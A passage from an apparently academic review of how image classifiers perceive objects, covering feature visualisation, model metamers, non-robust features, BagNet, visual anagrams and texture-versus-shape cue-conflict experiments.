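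The trade-off between legibility and faithfulness may be less strict than Offert and Bell suggest. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) generated pictures for ImageNet classes and tested whether the network they came from classified them correctly. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, correctly classified only 21% of the pictures made with a standard method and 29% of those made with a newer one. Their own method adjusts the image until the activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those produced by real photographs of the class, instead of maximising an activation. ResNet-50 classified 99.9% of these pictures correctly.

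VITAL's pictures were easier to recognise, both for the network itself and for others. A separate model that matches images with text assigned the right class to 67% of them, compared with 7% of the standard method's pictures and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also found VITAL's pictures clearer. But the method uses statistics from real photographs of the class, so a viewer cannot tell how much of a picture reflects the classifier and how much the photographs. Görgün and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that use a generator.

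They visualised the three units that contributed most to each of several classes, and the pictures also offer hints about part-for-whole shortcuts. The pictures for "zebra" showed stripes and the texture of the coat, and those for a breed of dog showed legs, ears and particular colours. This suggests that the network gives weight to such parts and surfaces, but not that stripes without a zebra's body would be enough for the label.

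All the methods that Görgün and colleagues tested had trouble with complex spatial arrangements. This weakens the case for a bias in meaning, because the method of generating the picture, rather than the network, may have jumbled the parts. They also question how well activation maximisation separates causes from coincidences, an ability that *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* presents as a strength of the technique. For example, a unit that detects an animal's face may also respond somewhat to grass, because animals in the training photographs often stand on it. Grass can then appear in the unit's picture even though it is irrelevant to what the unit detects.

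Researchers still have no agreed way to measure how well feature visualisations explain a network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies feature visualisation to image generators, therefore judges its results by eye. It repeats each visualisation from five random starting points, then compares the results with dataset images and with the effect of strengthening the same feature while the generator is producing an image.

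### Images that a model treats as equivalent

Neuroscientists at MIT generated images to find out which differences a network ignores (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*). They borrowed the idea from research on colour, where metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look the same to people. They took a photograph and recorded the activations it produced at one stage of a network. Then they gradually changed an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. Later stages receive only the output of earlier ones, so the rest of the network also responded to both images in nearly the same way.

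The researchers deliberately left out the constraints that make visualisations look natural. They kept a generated image only if its activations matched the original photograph's far better than those of unrelated photographs did, and if the network gave it the same label as the original. People then sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Images matched at an early stage of the network looked much like the original photographs, but people did little better than chance on images matched at the last stages. This happened with all ten standard vision networks tested, including five trained on larger datasets. *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, shows an image that looks like coloured static but that the network classifies as a bear.

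A preference for texture does not explain the result. Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained on images with unreliable textures, which is known to make networks rely more on shape. People found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise. Offert and Bell's link between illegible noise and texture preference therefore needs qualifying, since reducing the preference need not reduce the noise.

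Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable. In this method, developers make tiny changes to the training images that are designed to fool the network, and train it to give the right label anyway. People recognised the resulting metamers more often than those from standard networks, though still less often than photographs. Random changes of the same size did not help. Adding a smoothness constraint to a standard network's metamers also made them more recognisable, but less so than adversarial training did. Some of the illegibility that Offert and Bell describe therefore depends on how developers train a network, and a change in training can reduce it without any retouching of the images.

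The researchers also changed the architecture of one network so that it removed fine detail before shrinking its internal image. Metamers from its middle stages became easier to recognise, while those from its final stages improved little. The training images were the same, so the data alone cannot explain the improvement in the middle stages.

Other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, which suggests that many of the differences it ignores are peculiar to that network. People might have similar peculiarities, but researchers cannot test this because they cannot measure brain activity in enough detail. Feather and colleagues argue that networks can avoid such peculiarities, since changes in training and architecture reduced them.

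The experiment measures perceptual bias well because it compares which images networks treat as the same with which images people treat as the same, but it does not measure excess reliance. Users are unlikely to submit coloured static to a bear classifier, and training on ordinary photographs does not teach a network to reject it.

Models also differ in how they sort ordinary pictures. In *Ethology of Latent Spaces*, Boisnard (2026) uses the term "algorithmic sensitivity" for a model's tendency to give some properties more weight than others. He compared three models trained on captioned images (OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP and Google's SigLIP) on 301 artworks from the fifteenth to the twentieth century. Each model turns images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared. Boisnard used the difference between the numbers for "apolitical neutral" and "political engaged" as a scale, and measured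 where each artwork fell on it. SigLIP put 59.4% of the works on the political side, and OpenCLIP put 4%.

The models' results also differed on properties that seem more objective. SigLIP put 6.9% of the works nearer to "human body-face" than to "building-landscape", compared with 59.7% for OpenAI's CLIP. These percentages depend on where the midpoint falls in each model, so the rankings are better evidence, because two models could rank the artworks identically and still produce very different percentages. OpenAI's CLIP ranked photographs of Joseph Kosuth's neon works among the brightest images, although they have black backgrounds and few bright pixels. Boisnard suggests that the model had learned to connect the word "neon" with light. SigLIP ranked paintings by Rembrandt and Vermeer among the darkest, which fits their actual brightness better. The three models differ in training images,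 architecture and training method, so the comparison cannot show which of these is responsible.

### When unfamiliar features predict well

One objection to the idea of perceptual bias is that a different way of seeing is not a mistake if it gives the right answers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides the main evidence for this objection. Adversarial examples are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network label them wrongly. The paper argues that these changes often work because they alter features that people cannot see but that do predict the label.

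In its definitions, y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and f(x) is the strength of a feature in image x, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning the feature tends to point to the correct class. It is *non-robust* if an opponent can push that average below zero by making only tiny changes to each image.

To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues took images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and assigned each a random new label. They made tiny changes to each image until a standard network gave it the new label. To a person, the resulting training set was full of obvious mistakes, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after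 normal training and 10% for guessing.

In another version, they replaced each label with the next one in a fixed order, so that all the dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the higher figure, because any visible trace of the original object would have led the network to the wrong answer. The network must have learned something invisible to people that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

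Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Like Offert and Bell, they think that making visualisations look natural hides features the network uses. They conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on such features, and that to get both, developers would have to build human assumptions into the training.

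The experiment shows that some unfamiliar features are predictive, but a predictive feature can still receive too much weight, as feathers do under the feathers rule. Researchers would have to compare the network with the best possible classifier to rule out excess reliance on invisible features. Even if the network matched that classifier, perceptual bias would remain, because users do not expect invisible patterns to determine how a picture is labeled.

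In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner questions whether a predictive feature must belong to the thing in the picture. Buckner compares some of these features to lens flare, which helps to locate a light source but depends as much on the lens as on the light for its appearance. Lens flare is an artifact, which is neither random noise nor a property of the scene. But a feature is not an artifact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that are invisible to most people.

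Buckner proposes three ways to tell the difference. Researchers could work out which design choices produce which features, check whether very different methods find the same ones, and test whether acting on a feature changes the thing it is supposed to describe. He adds that what counts as an artifact depends on the purpose, since a film director may want lens flare.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, ran a test close to the second of these proposals. They made versions of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on them to predict labels, match altered copies of an image, fill in hidden patches or remove noise. Only the first of these four objectives used labels. The researchers then measured how accurately a simple classifier could name objects from what each network had learned, as a fraction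 of the accuracy reached after training on the original images. In the worst case across the four objectives, robust features kept 79% of that accuracy and non-robust features kept 31%.

They conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one way of training. Having extracted these features from a network trained on labels cannot fully explain this result, because the robust features also came from a network trained on labels and carried over well. The result is compatible with the finding that non-robust features predict labels, but it shows that their value depends heavily on the training objective.

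Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the result with apparently mislabelled images but found that it does not cover every adversarial example. They reasoned that a change affecting a genuine feature of the data should also affect other networks trained on that data, so they trained four more copies of the network from different random starting weights and checked whether each altered image changed the copies' answers too. Some did, while others exploited a flaw in a single network, which they call an *adversarial bug*. Bugs were common among the smallest changes, and larger changes mostly affected features of the data.

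Crawford and colleagues also cropped, flipped or slightly rotated the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while 86% of those designed not to fool other networks went back to the correct label. A defence based on predictive features therefore works only for the errors that networks share. It offers little support for the metamers that only one network recognises, although metamers show what a network ignores rather than which features it uses.

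## Evidence from models limited to small patches and from rearranged objects

Feature visualisations suggest that a network gives weight to stripes or ears, but they don't show how accurately a classifier could label images from such details alone. Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* by building a classifier that evaluates each small patch of an image separately. Other researchers have rearranged an object's parts to see whether the model's predictions change.

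### A classifier that adds up patches

The BagNet model revives bag-of-features classification, a method from before deep learning. Bag-of-features classifiers counted small visual patterns in an image and ignored where they occurred, much as a bag-of-words program sorts documents by counting their words and ignoring the order. The best of them reached 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which means that the correct label was among the five highest-scoring classes for 75% of images.

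BagNet divides an image into overlapping square patches, and a CNN scores each patch for every ImageNet class. The model then averages each class's scores over all the patches and predicts the class with the highest average. Moving a patch to another part of the image would not change the averages.

Brendel and Bethge made BagNet by altering ResNet-50. They replaced many of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters so that information could not spread beyond a patch. They trained versions with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide on images 224 pixels wide. The largest patch covers about 2% of the image.

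Because the model only adds up scores, the effects of separate changes to an image also add up. Let ℓ(x) be the score of one class for image x, and let each δᵢ be a change to a different region, such as a grey square that hides it. As long as the regions are more than a patch's width apart,

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σδᵢ) = Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

The left side is how much the score falls when all the changes are made together, and the right side is the sum of the falls when each is made alone. If hiding a bicycle's front wheel lowers the "bicycle" score by 2 points and hiding the rear wheel also lowers it by 2, hiding both must lower it by exactly 4, because no patch contains both wheels and nothing in the model relates them.

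Brendel and Bethge illustrate this with an image of five loose wheels, which would carry more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. This holds only if the three extra wheels add more to the score than the patches showing a frame and saddle. Either way, BagNet cannot detect whether a frame connects the wheels.

BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with 33-pixel patches. With 17-pixel patches it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the CNN that started the deep learning boom in image recognition in 2012. BagNet works almost as well when it only counts the patches that favour each class. When the researchers replaced every patch score in the 33-pixel model with one or zero, depending on whether it passed a threshold, accuracy fell by only 3–4% at the best thresholds.

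This result is evidence about ImageNet as much as about neural networks. Small details, regardless of their arrangement, are enough to narrow most ImageNet photographs down to a few classes. But BagNet, like the classifier trained on tightly cropped photographs in the feathers example, can use only such details. A network that can relate distant regions might work differently.

### Beaks, keys and fingers

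Because every patch has its own scores, Brendel and Bethge were able to find the patches that gave the most evidence for a class, in photographs of that class and in photographs of other things.

| What the patch shows | What it is evidence for | Where it misleads | Type of cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beak | Flamingo | Other birds, such as storks | Part |
| Keys | Handheld computer | Typewriters | Part |
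| Printed text | Book jacket | T-shirts and websites | Surface |
| A suit meeting a neck | Groom | Many other classes | Part |
| Fingers on a greenish background | Tench, a large fish | Not reported | Context |

The beak is a part-for-whole shortcut because it belongs to the flamingo, whereas the fingers are a context shortcut because they belong to the angler, who typically holds up the tench. Neuhaus and colleagues found the same link between fingers and fish in other networks. A developer could weaken this link by adding photographs of tench in the water, but weakening the link between beaks and flamingos would require unrepresentative photographs.

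BagNet uses cues from objects and backgrounds in the same way, so a person has to look at the patches to tell them apart. In a small random sample of test images, most of the evidence came from the objects, such as the eyes and legs of animals. Broad backgrounds, like the forest behind a deer, contributed little. A model limited to small patches therefore does not necessarily rely on context.

Some of BagNet's mistakes are understandable when the patches are viewed individually. It labeled a picture of a cleaver with sliced cucumber "Granny Smith", and the patches that most influenced this label showed the green, apple-like edges of the slices. VGG-16, an ordinary CNN released in 2014, also misclassified this picture.

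### Whether ordinary networks work the same way

Brendel and Bethge tested whether VGG-16 also ignores arrangement by scrambling photographs with a texture synthesis program. The program creates a new image in which a network's internal features occur about as often as in the original, but in different places. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled images, while people found them much harder to recognise.

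The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the program preserves the features that a network responds to, which may not be the ones people need. The test does show that VGG-16 can usually classify images without their original layout. The researchers could not repeat it on ResNet or DenseNet, two families of deeper CNNs, because texture synthesis does not work well with them.

They tested the additivity equation on all of these networks by dividing each image into a grid and covering about a quarter of the squares with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, the separate effects nearly added up to the joint effect when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. The deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant regions.

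A network can show more interaction between parts without using information about how they fit together. Suppose one wheel is enough to make a network confident that an image shows a bicycle. Hiding either wheel alone would then barely lower its confidence, but hiding both would lower it by much more than the sum of the two separate effects, even if the network did not use the wheels' positions.

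In another test, the researchers hid the 100 small squares that most influenced BagNet's predictions, which together cover about 13% of the image. When the squares came from the 17-pixel version of BagNet, VGG-16's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.15. The average for ResNet-152, a much deeper network, fell to 0.37. BagNet was better at finding the important regions than four standard methods that examine the tested network directly. Hiding the regions selected by the best of those methods lowered ResNet-152's average only to 0.48.

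The networks thus depend on many of the same regions as BagNet. But hiding the beak would also hurt a network that recognised birds by the arrangement of beak, wings and legs, because that network would need to find the beak. Brendel and Bethge conclude that many networks trained on ImageNet follow a bag-of-features strategy at least in part. The evidence is strong for VGG-16 and weaker for the deeper networks. Testing the role of arrangement directly requires images that keep the parts and change only how they fit together.

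### Rearranged silhouettes

In 2018, Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, on black silhouettes of a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. The correct label was among the model's top five for all six. They then moved the parts of each object around while leaving most of the local edges intact. The correct label was still in the top five for every object except the shirt, for which VGG-19 gave "sweatshirt".

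Ten people correctly named 23% of the rearranged silhouettes when they saw them for one second, and 37% with unlimited time. They named about 95% of intact silhouettes. Some recognised the parts but not the object. For example, one person who saw the violin reported pieces of a broken guitar.

The researchers then kept the overall shape of the six objects but gave them jagged edges. VGG-19 did not rank the right label in its top five for any of them, and the right label's average rank was about 96th. A new group of ten people named 92% of the objects correctly after one second and 97% with unlimited time.

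Six silhouettes are a small basis for Baker and colleagues' conclusion that such networks have no access to global shape, especially since the researchers chose silhouettes the network already recognised. Rearranging them also had some effect, since the probability of the right label was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes. Jagged edges remove one cue but add a misleading one, and VGG-19 often labelled the jagged objects as curly-haired dogs, such as poodles.

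One mistake from the same study closely resembles the feathers rule. VGG-19's first choice for an intact silhouette of a porcupine was "bald eagle". Baker and colleagues suggest that the spines shared features with feathers, although a porcupine as a whole looks nothing like an eagle.

Baker and Elder (2022) applied the same idea to a larger set of animal silhouettes in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. According to eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, these "Frankensteins" confused people but not the networks.

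### Visual anagrams

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that plain silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. They offer a stricter test using visual anagrams, which are pictures whose pieces form a different picture when rearranged, as the letters of "listen" form "silent". Each anagram is a four-by-four grid of square pieces that might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

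The researchers made the anagrams with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text description. At every step, the generator estimated what to remove to produce a wolf in the first arrangement, and what to remove to produce an elephant in the second. The software rearranged the second estimate to match the first arrangement and combined the two, so the same pieces gradually formed a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. All the descriptions specified black paint on a grey background, so that colour and texture would not reveal the animal.

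The *Configural Shape Score* is the share of pairs for which a model labels both pictures correctly:

score = pairs with both pictures correct / all pairs

There are nine possible animals, so guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A model that recognised the pieces perfectly but ignored their arrangement would score zero, because it would give both pictures the same label and so never get both right.

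Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models on 72 pairs. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Model | How it learned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Labelled images | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labelled images | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | Labelled images | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | Labelled images | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (vision transformer) | Unlabelled images | 61.1% |
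| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | Captioned images | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (vision transformer) | Captioned images | 77.8% |

People saw each picture for three quarters of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of nine icons. The best recent models came close to the human score, so the conclusion that networks have no access to global shape does not hold for them. It is still roughly right for BagNet and fits many older CNNs fairly well.

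Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the difference. ViT-B/16's top prediction is correct for about 76% of ImageNet images, and the SigLIP model, which has the same basic architecture, is correct for about 75%. Yet the SigLIP model's anagram score is more than three times as high.

Rearranging the pieces also creates new borders between them, and a model might use clues there without using the whole animal. The researchers test for this with BagNet, whose patches can straddle a border. Its near-chance scores suggest that small details at the borders are not enough. The scores are weaker evidence about larger details, because each piece is 64 pixels wide and BagNet's largest patch is only about half that.

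The unusual painted style does not explain the low scores either, because even low-scoring models could often classify one picture in a pair correctly. The number of pictures does not explain the results, since Doshi and colleagues repeated the test with 1,440 pairs and the new scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the old ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

### Less texture does not mean more shape

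Developers can discourage a network from relying on texture by repainting its training images in random styles, so that an object's surface no longer indicates its label. Networks trained on these *stylised* images are more likely to classify by outline in a cue conflict, such as the cat in elephant skin. Many researchers have taken this as evidence that the networks have learned to recognise shape.

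Stylised training made little or no difference in the anagram test. Adversarial training and a method that passes on only the strongest activations in each layer also made little or no difference, although both make networks favour outlines in cue conflicts. Heat maps of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images often highlighted small, textured fragments rather than the whole object.

The two tests measure different things. A network may prefer outlines because it has become better at using shape or worse at using texture, and the outline it follows may be only a local contour. Across the 86 models, the anagram score and the preference for outlines correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Changing the images to make texture less useful therefore does not ensure that a network learns how parts fit together.

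Doshi and colleagues believe the training objective matters more. DINOv2 trains one network, which receives small crops of an image, to match the output of another network that receives a larger view. This rewards the model for working out the whole from a part. Captions may have a similar effect, because a caption describes the whole picture even when the model receives only a crop. Doshi and colleagues argue that learning to fill in missing pixels is not enough on its own.

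DINOv2 and SigLIP also learned from different, and generally much larger, collections of images than ViT-B/16, so comparing these models can't confirm this explanation. A comparison within one family of models gives better evidence that the learner matters. A vision transformer needs a way to record where each patch came from, and the standard ViT-B/16 learns a code for each fixed position in the image. Doshi and colleagues tested five versions that instead encode, wholly or partly, the patches' positions relative to one another. All five were trained on labelled images and scored between 38.9% and 52.8%, compared with 23.6% for the standard version.

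### How models combine distant pieces

Vision transformers combine information from different patches through attention, in which each patch draws on the others to varying degrees. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. When they let patches in one of the middle layers draw only on neighbours one or two steps away, the anagram score dropped sharply. When they instead blocked those neighbours and allowed more distant patches, the score hardly changed. The same restrictions had less effect on ViT-B/16, which scored poorly even without them.

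They also compared the models' internal representations of different pictures. In ResNet-50, the representations of a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces were more alike than those of two wolves made from different pieces, right up to the final layer. The same was true in EVA-CLIP's early layers, but in its later layers the two wolves became more alike than the wolf and the elephant, and by the end sharing pieces had no effect on similarity.

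A follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), separated a model's information about a patch's position from its information about the patch's content. In high-scoring models, the position information remains in the deeper layers, while the description of the content comes to include information from distant patches. Aniraj and colleagues found similar mixing in DINOv3 and treat it as a problem for interpreting the model, but it may also be how a model recognises a whole.

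According to the follow-up, vision transformers trained on labelled images fail the anagram test. That is too sweeping, because versions with relative positions got about half of the pairs right in the earlier study.

### Ability and use

The anagrams show whether a model *can* use arrangement when the pieces alone don't determine the answer. In an ordinary photograph the pieces usually help, so a model that scores well on the anagrams might still rely mainly on feathers and call a feather boa a bird. High-scoring models tended to handle visual noise better and to rely more on the object than on the background. Those results suggest that these models are less prone to other errors, but they don't test whether a model relies on one part of an object over the whole.

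A low score is good evidence of perceptual bias, because people expect a system that recognises wolves to detect when the pieces of a wolf form an elephant. It is weaker evidence of excess reliance. To demonstrate that, researchers would have to show that making more use of arrangement would improve the model's accuracy on the kind of images it was trained on. The existing scores are inconclusive. DINOv2-B/14 beats ViT-B/16 on both anagrams and ImageNet, but SigLIP's model beats ViT-B/16 only on anagrams, and all three were trained differently.

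Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNet to measure how well a classifier can do on a task using details of a given size. On ImageNet, the top prediction of the version with 33-pixel patches is correct 61% of the time, compared with 76% for ViT-B/16. Larger details or relations between regions therefore seem to add useful information, though the two models also differ in other ways. A model trained on a task where BagNet did poorly and other models did well would benefit more from using information beyond small parts.

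### Faces, letters and scenes

Some tasks do seem to make networks sensitive to how parts are arranged. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* tested CNNs trained on faces by swapping features such as the eyes or mouth, or by changing where the features were placed. The networks responded to the placement. The paper notes that the position of the windows does little to show that a building is a house, whereas the arrangement of a face is important to how people perceive it. Nearly everyone has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so detecting these features does little to help a network tell people apart.

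In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix trained networks on images composed of letters, which the networks could identify by either local details or spatial arrangement. Networks that learned from arrangement still performed well when the researchers rotated or resized the images or used new details. When both cues were available, arrangement had the greater influence. Neural networks therefore need not prefer local parts, though letters are much simpler than photographs of birds.

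Developers can also push a network away from local cues. *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks* describes ConfigNet, a network trained alongside a BagNet on digits whose colours matched their identity. When the researchers shuffled the colours, BagNet fell to chance (10%), while ConfigNet got 42.6% right. When they removed the shapes and left only the colours, BagNet got 80.2% right and ConfigNet 21.7%. BagNet had learned to rely mainly on colour and ConfigNet mainly on shape, although both were trained on the same digits.

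More recent systems can also be insensitive to how whole objects are arranged. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) tested automatic evaluators, which score how well a computer-generated 3D scene matches a written description. When the researchers removed everything but the largest object, the evaluators preferred the intact scene in 73–92% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. When they kept all the objects but scrambled the layout, most evaluators preferred the intact scene only 55–66% of the time. The figure for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 56.3%. The highest score was no more than 71%, and it came from an evaluator that doesn't use the description and may simply have responded to odd-looking scenes. These tests moved whole objects rather than parts of one object, so evaluators that did poorly on them might still detect a misplaced part, such as a wing.

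## Evidence from images with conflicting or removed cues

Anagrams test whether a network can use the arrangement of parts. Researchers have studied which cues networks do use by putting cues in conflict within one image, removing them one at a time, or presenting each on its own. Most of these studies tested ResNet-50, and their conclusions changed with the method. Researchers have concluded in turn that ResNet-50 follows texture, that it depends mainly on local shape, that it recognises shape and texture about equally well, and that it depends more on texture than on shape.

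### Cats in elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether CNNs recognize objects mainly by texture or, as many researchers once assumed, by combining edges into parts and parts into whole objects. CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. But such pictures also look nothing like the photographs in the training set, and that alone might explain the networks' poor results. The researchers therefore wanted more natural-looking images in which shape and texture pointed to different classes.

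The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes. Five classes were animals, such as cats and elephants, and eleven were manufactured objects, such as knives, clocks and trucks. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three for each class. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while those for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. The researchers kept only pictures that all four of their networks labelled correctly.

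They combined the two sets with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. The software uses a CNN to describe both pictures, then adjusts a new image until it has the content of the first and the surface statistics of the second. They made five images for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class, 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same class.

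Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers translated ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the same 16. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

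On images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, 95.9% of people's answers that matched either class matched the shape. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks gave the texture's class more often than the shape's.

In controls run by Geirhos and colleagues, people told to ignore the shape and name the texture still mostly named the shape. A network trained on Open Images, a different photo collection, had much the same texture bias as one trained on ImageNet. Training ResNet-50 on stylised images raised its shape bias to 81%, so the researchers attributed the texture bias to ImageNet's images rather than to the architecture. They suggested that texture may be a shortcut, since a network that can label ImageNet from texture gains little by learning anything else.

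### The same network with a white background

Style transfer spreads the texture over the entire picture, while the object fills only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that this gave texture an unfair advantage. When they replaced the background of each image with white, the shape bias of a standard ResNet-50 rose from 21% to 66%, with no retraining or change in scoring.

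They then shrank the objects. Halving an object's width and height cuts its textured area to a quarter but its outline only to half its length, so shape should have more influence relative to texture. They also reported how often the network's answer matched either cue, so readers can work out the share of each kind of answer.

| Test images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
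|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| White background | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66% |
| White background, object at half size | 50% | 7% | 43% | 88% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 38% | 5% | 57% | 89% |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. When the objects were shrunk from half to quarter size, the network recognised fewer shapes, but its shape bias rose slightly because texture answers fell even faster.

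Earlier, Geirhos and colleagues had filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. Their CNNs still favoured texture, though less strongly than on style-transfer images. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the contours inside an object, which style transfer preserves but silhouettes lack.

Other researchers have confirmed that the background affects shape bias. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded out the background texture, and the shape bias of every model they tested rose steadily. Doshi and colleagues masked the background for the same 86 models they had tested on anagrams, and found large increases in shape bias in all of them. For ordinary networks, masking the background raised shape bias about as much as training on stylised images would have.

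The objects' shapes were the same with and without the background, so a measure of how well a network processes shape should not have changed this much. But a white background also biases the test, because it makes the outline stand out. When Wolff and Wolff used landscapes as backgrounds instead, the shape bias was 55%. The network's preference therefore depends heavily on how much of each cue the test image contains, and no amount is obviously fair.

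### Preference and reliance

Even a fair cue-conflict test would measure only the network's *preference*, meaning which cue determines its answer when two cues disagree. It would not measure *reliance*, which is how much the network's accuracy on ordinary images depends on a cue.

A classifier can follow one cue whenever two cues conflict and still lose no accuracy when that cue is removed. Suppose a classifier gives "bird" three points for feathers and two for a bird's body, gives "cat" two points for a cat's body, and picks the label with the most points. It labels a cat's body covered in feathers "bird", by three points to two. If someone removes the feathers from a photograph of a bird but leaves the body visible, "bird" still gets two points and "cat" gets none, so the label stays correct.

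A network can also rely on a cue that another cue overrides when the two conflict. For example, a classifier that follows the feathers when they conflict with the body will still depend on the body for most of its correct answers if most photographs are too blurred to show feathers.

Burgert and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that researchers should measure reliance by removing cues. They also make three criticisms of the images and procedure that Geirhos and colleagues used:

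- The "texture" in the images includes colour and pieces of shape. In one image, a boat's shape carries a chair texture in which parts of chairs are still visible.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object. Since CNNs combine evidence from across the image, this favours the texture's class.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

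The white-background experiments strongly support the criticism about coverage. The effect of the icons remains uncertain because Burgert and colleagues used written class names in their own study but did not repeat the conflict test with those names.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues used 50 ImageNet photographs for each of the 16 classes and made four altered versions of each photograph. To remove global shape, they cut the photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. To remove local shape, they did the same with a six-by-six grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

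Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, again for a fifth of a second, and could answer that the image was not clear. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
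| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| MobileNetV3 (a small CNN) | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (vision transformer trained on captioned images) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture but nearly three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture and that the older ones depend mainly on local shape. In a further test, the network depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The exceptions included zebras, corn, spiders' webs and stone walls, which have distinctive repeating patterns.

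The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so each piece is about 75 pixels wide in the coarser grid and 37 in the finer one. A square detail 30 pixels wide, placed at random, has about a 48% chance of falling within a single piece in the coarser grid and about a 5% chance in the finer one. For a detail 10 pixels wide, the chances are about 82% and 59%. The sharp fall in ResNet-50's accuracy is therefore consistent with a network that uses details a few tens of pixels wide. "Local shape" here means shape at that scale, about the size of an eye or a wheel in many photographs. But details of that size can also include patches of coarse texture, like a zebra's stripes, so the finer shuffle does not remove only shape.

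Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew the borders between shuffled pieces over the intact photograph. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the borders alone and 7% after a full shuffle, so the borders explain much of the loss, but not all of it. For ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, the scores were 91% and 35%, so the borders mattered much less.

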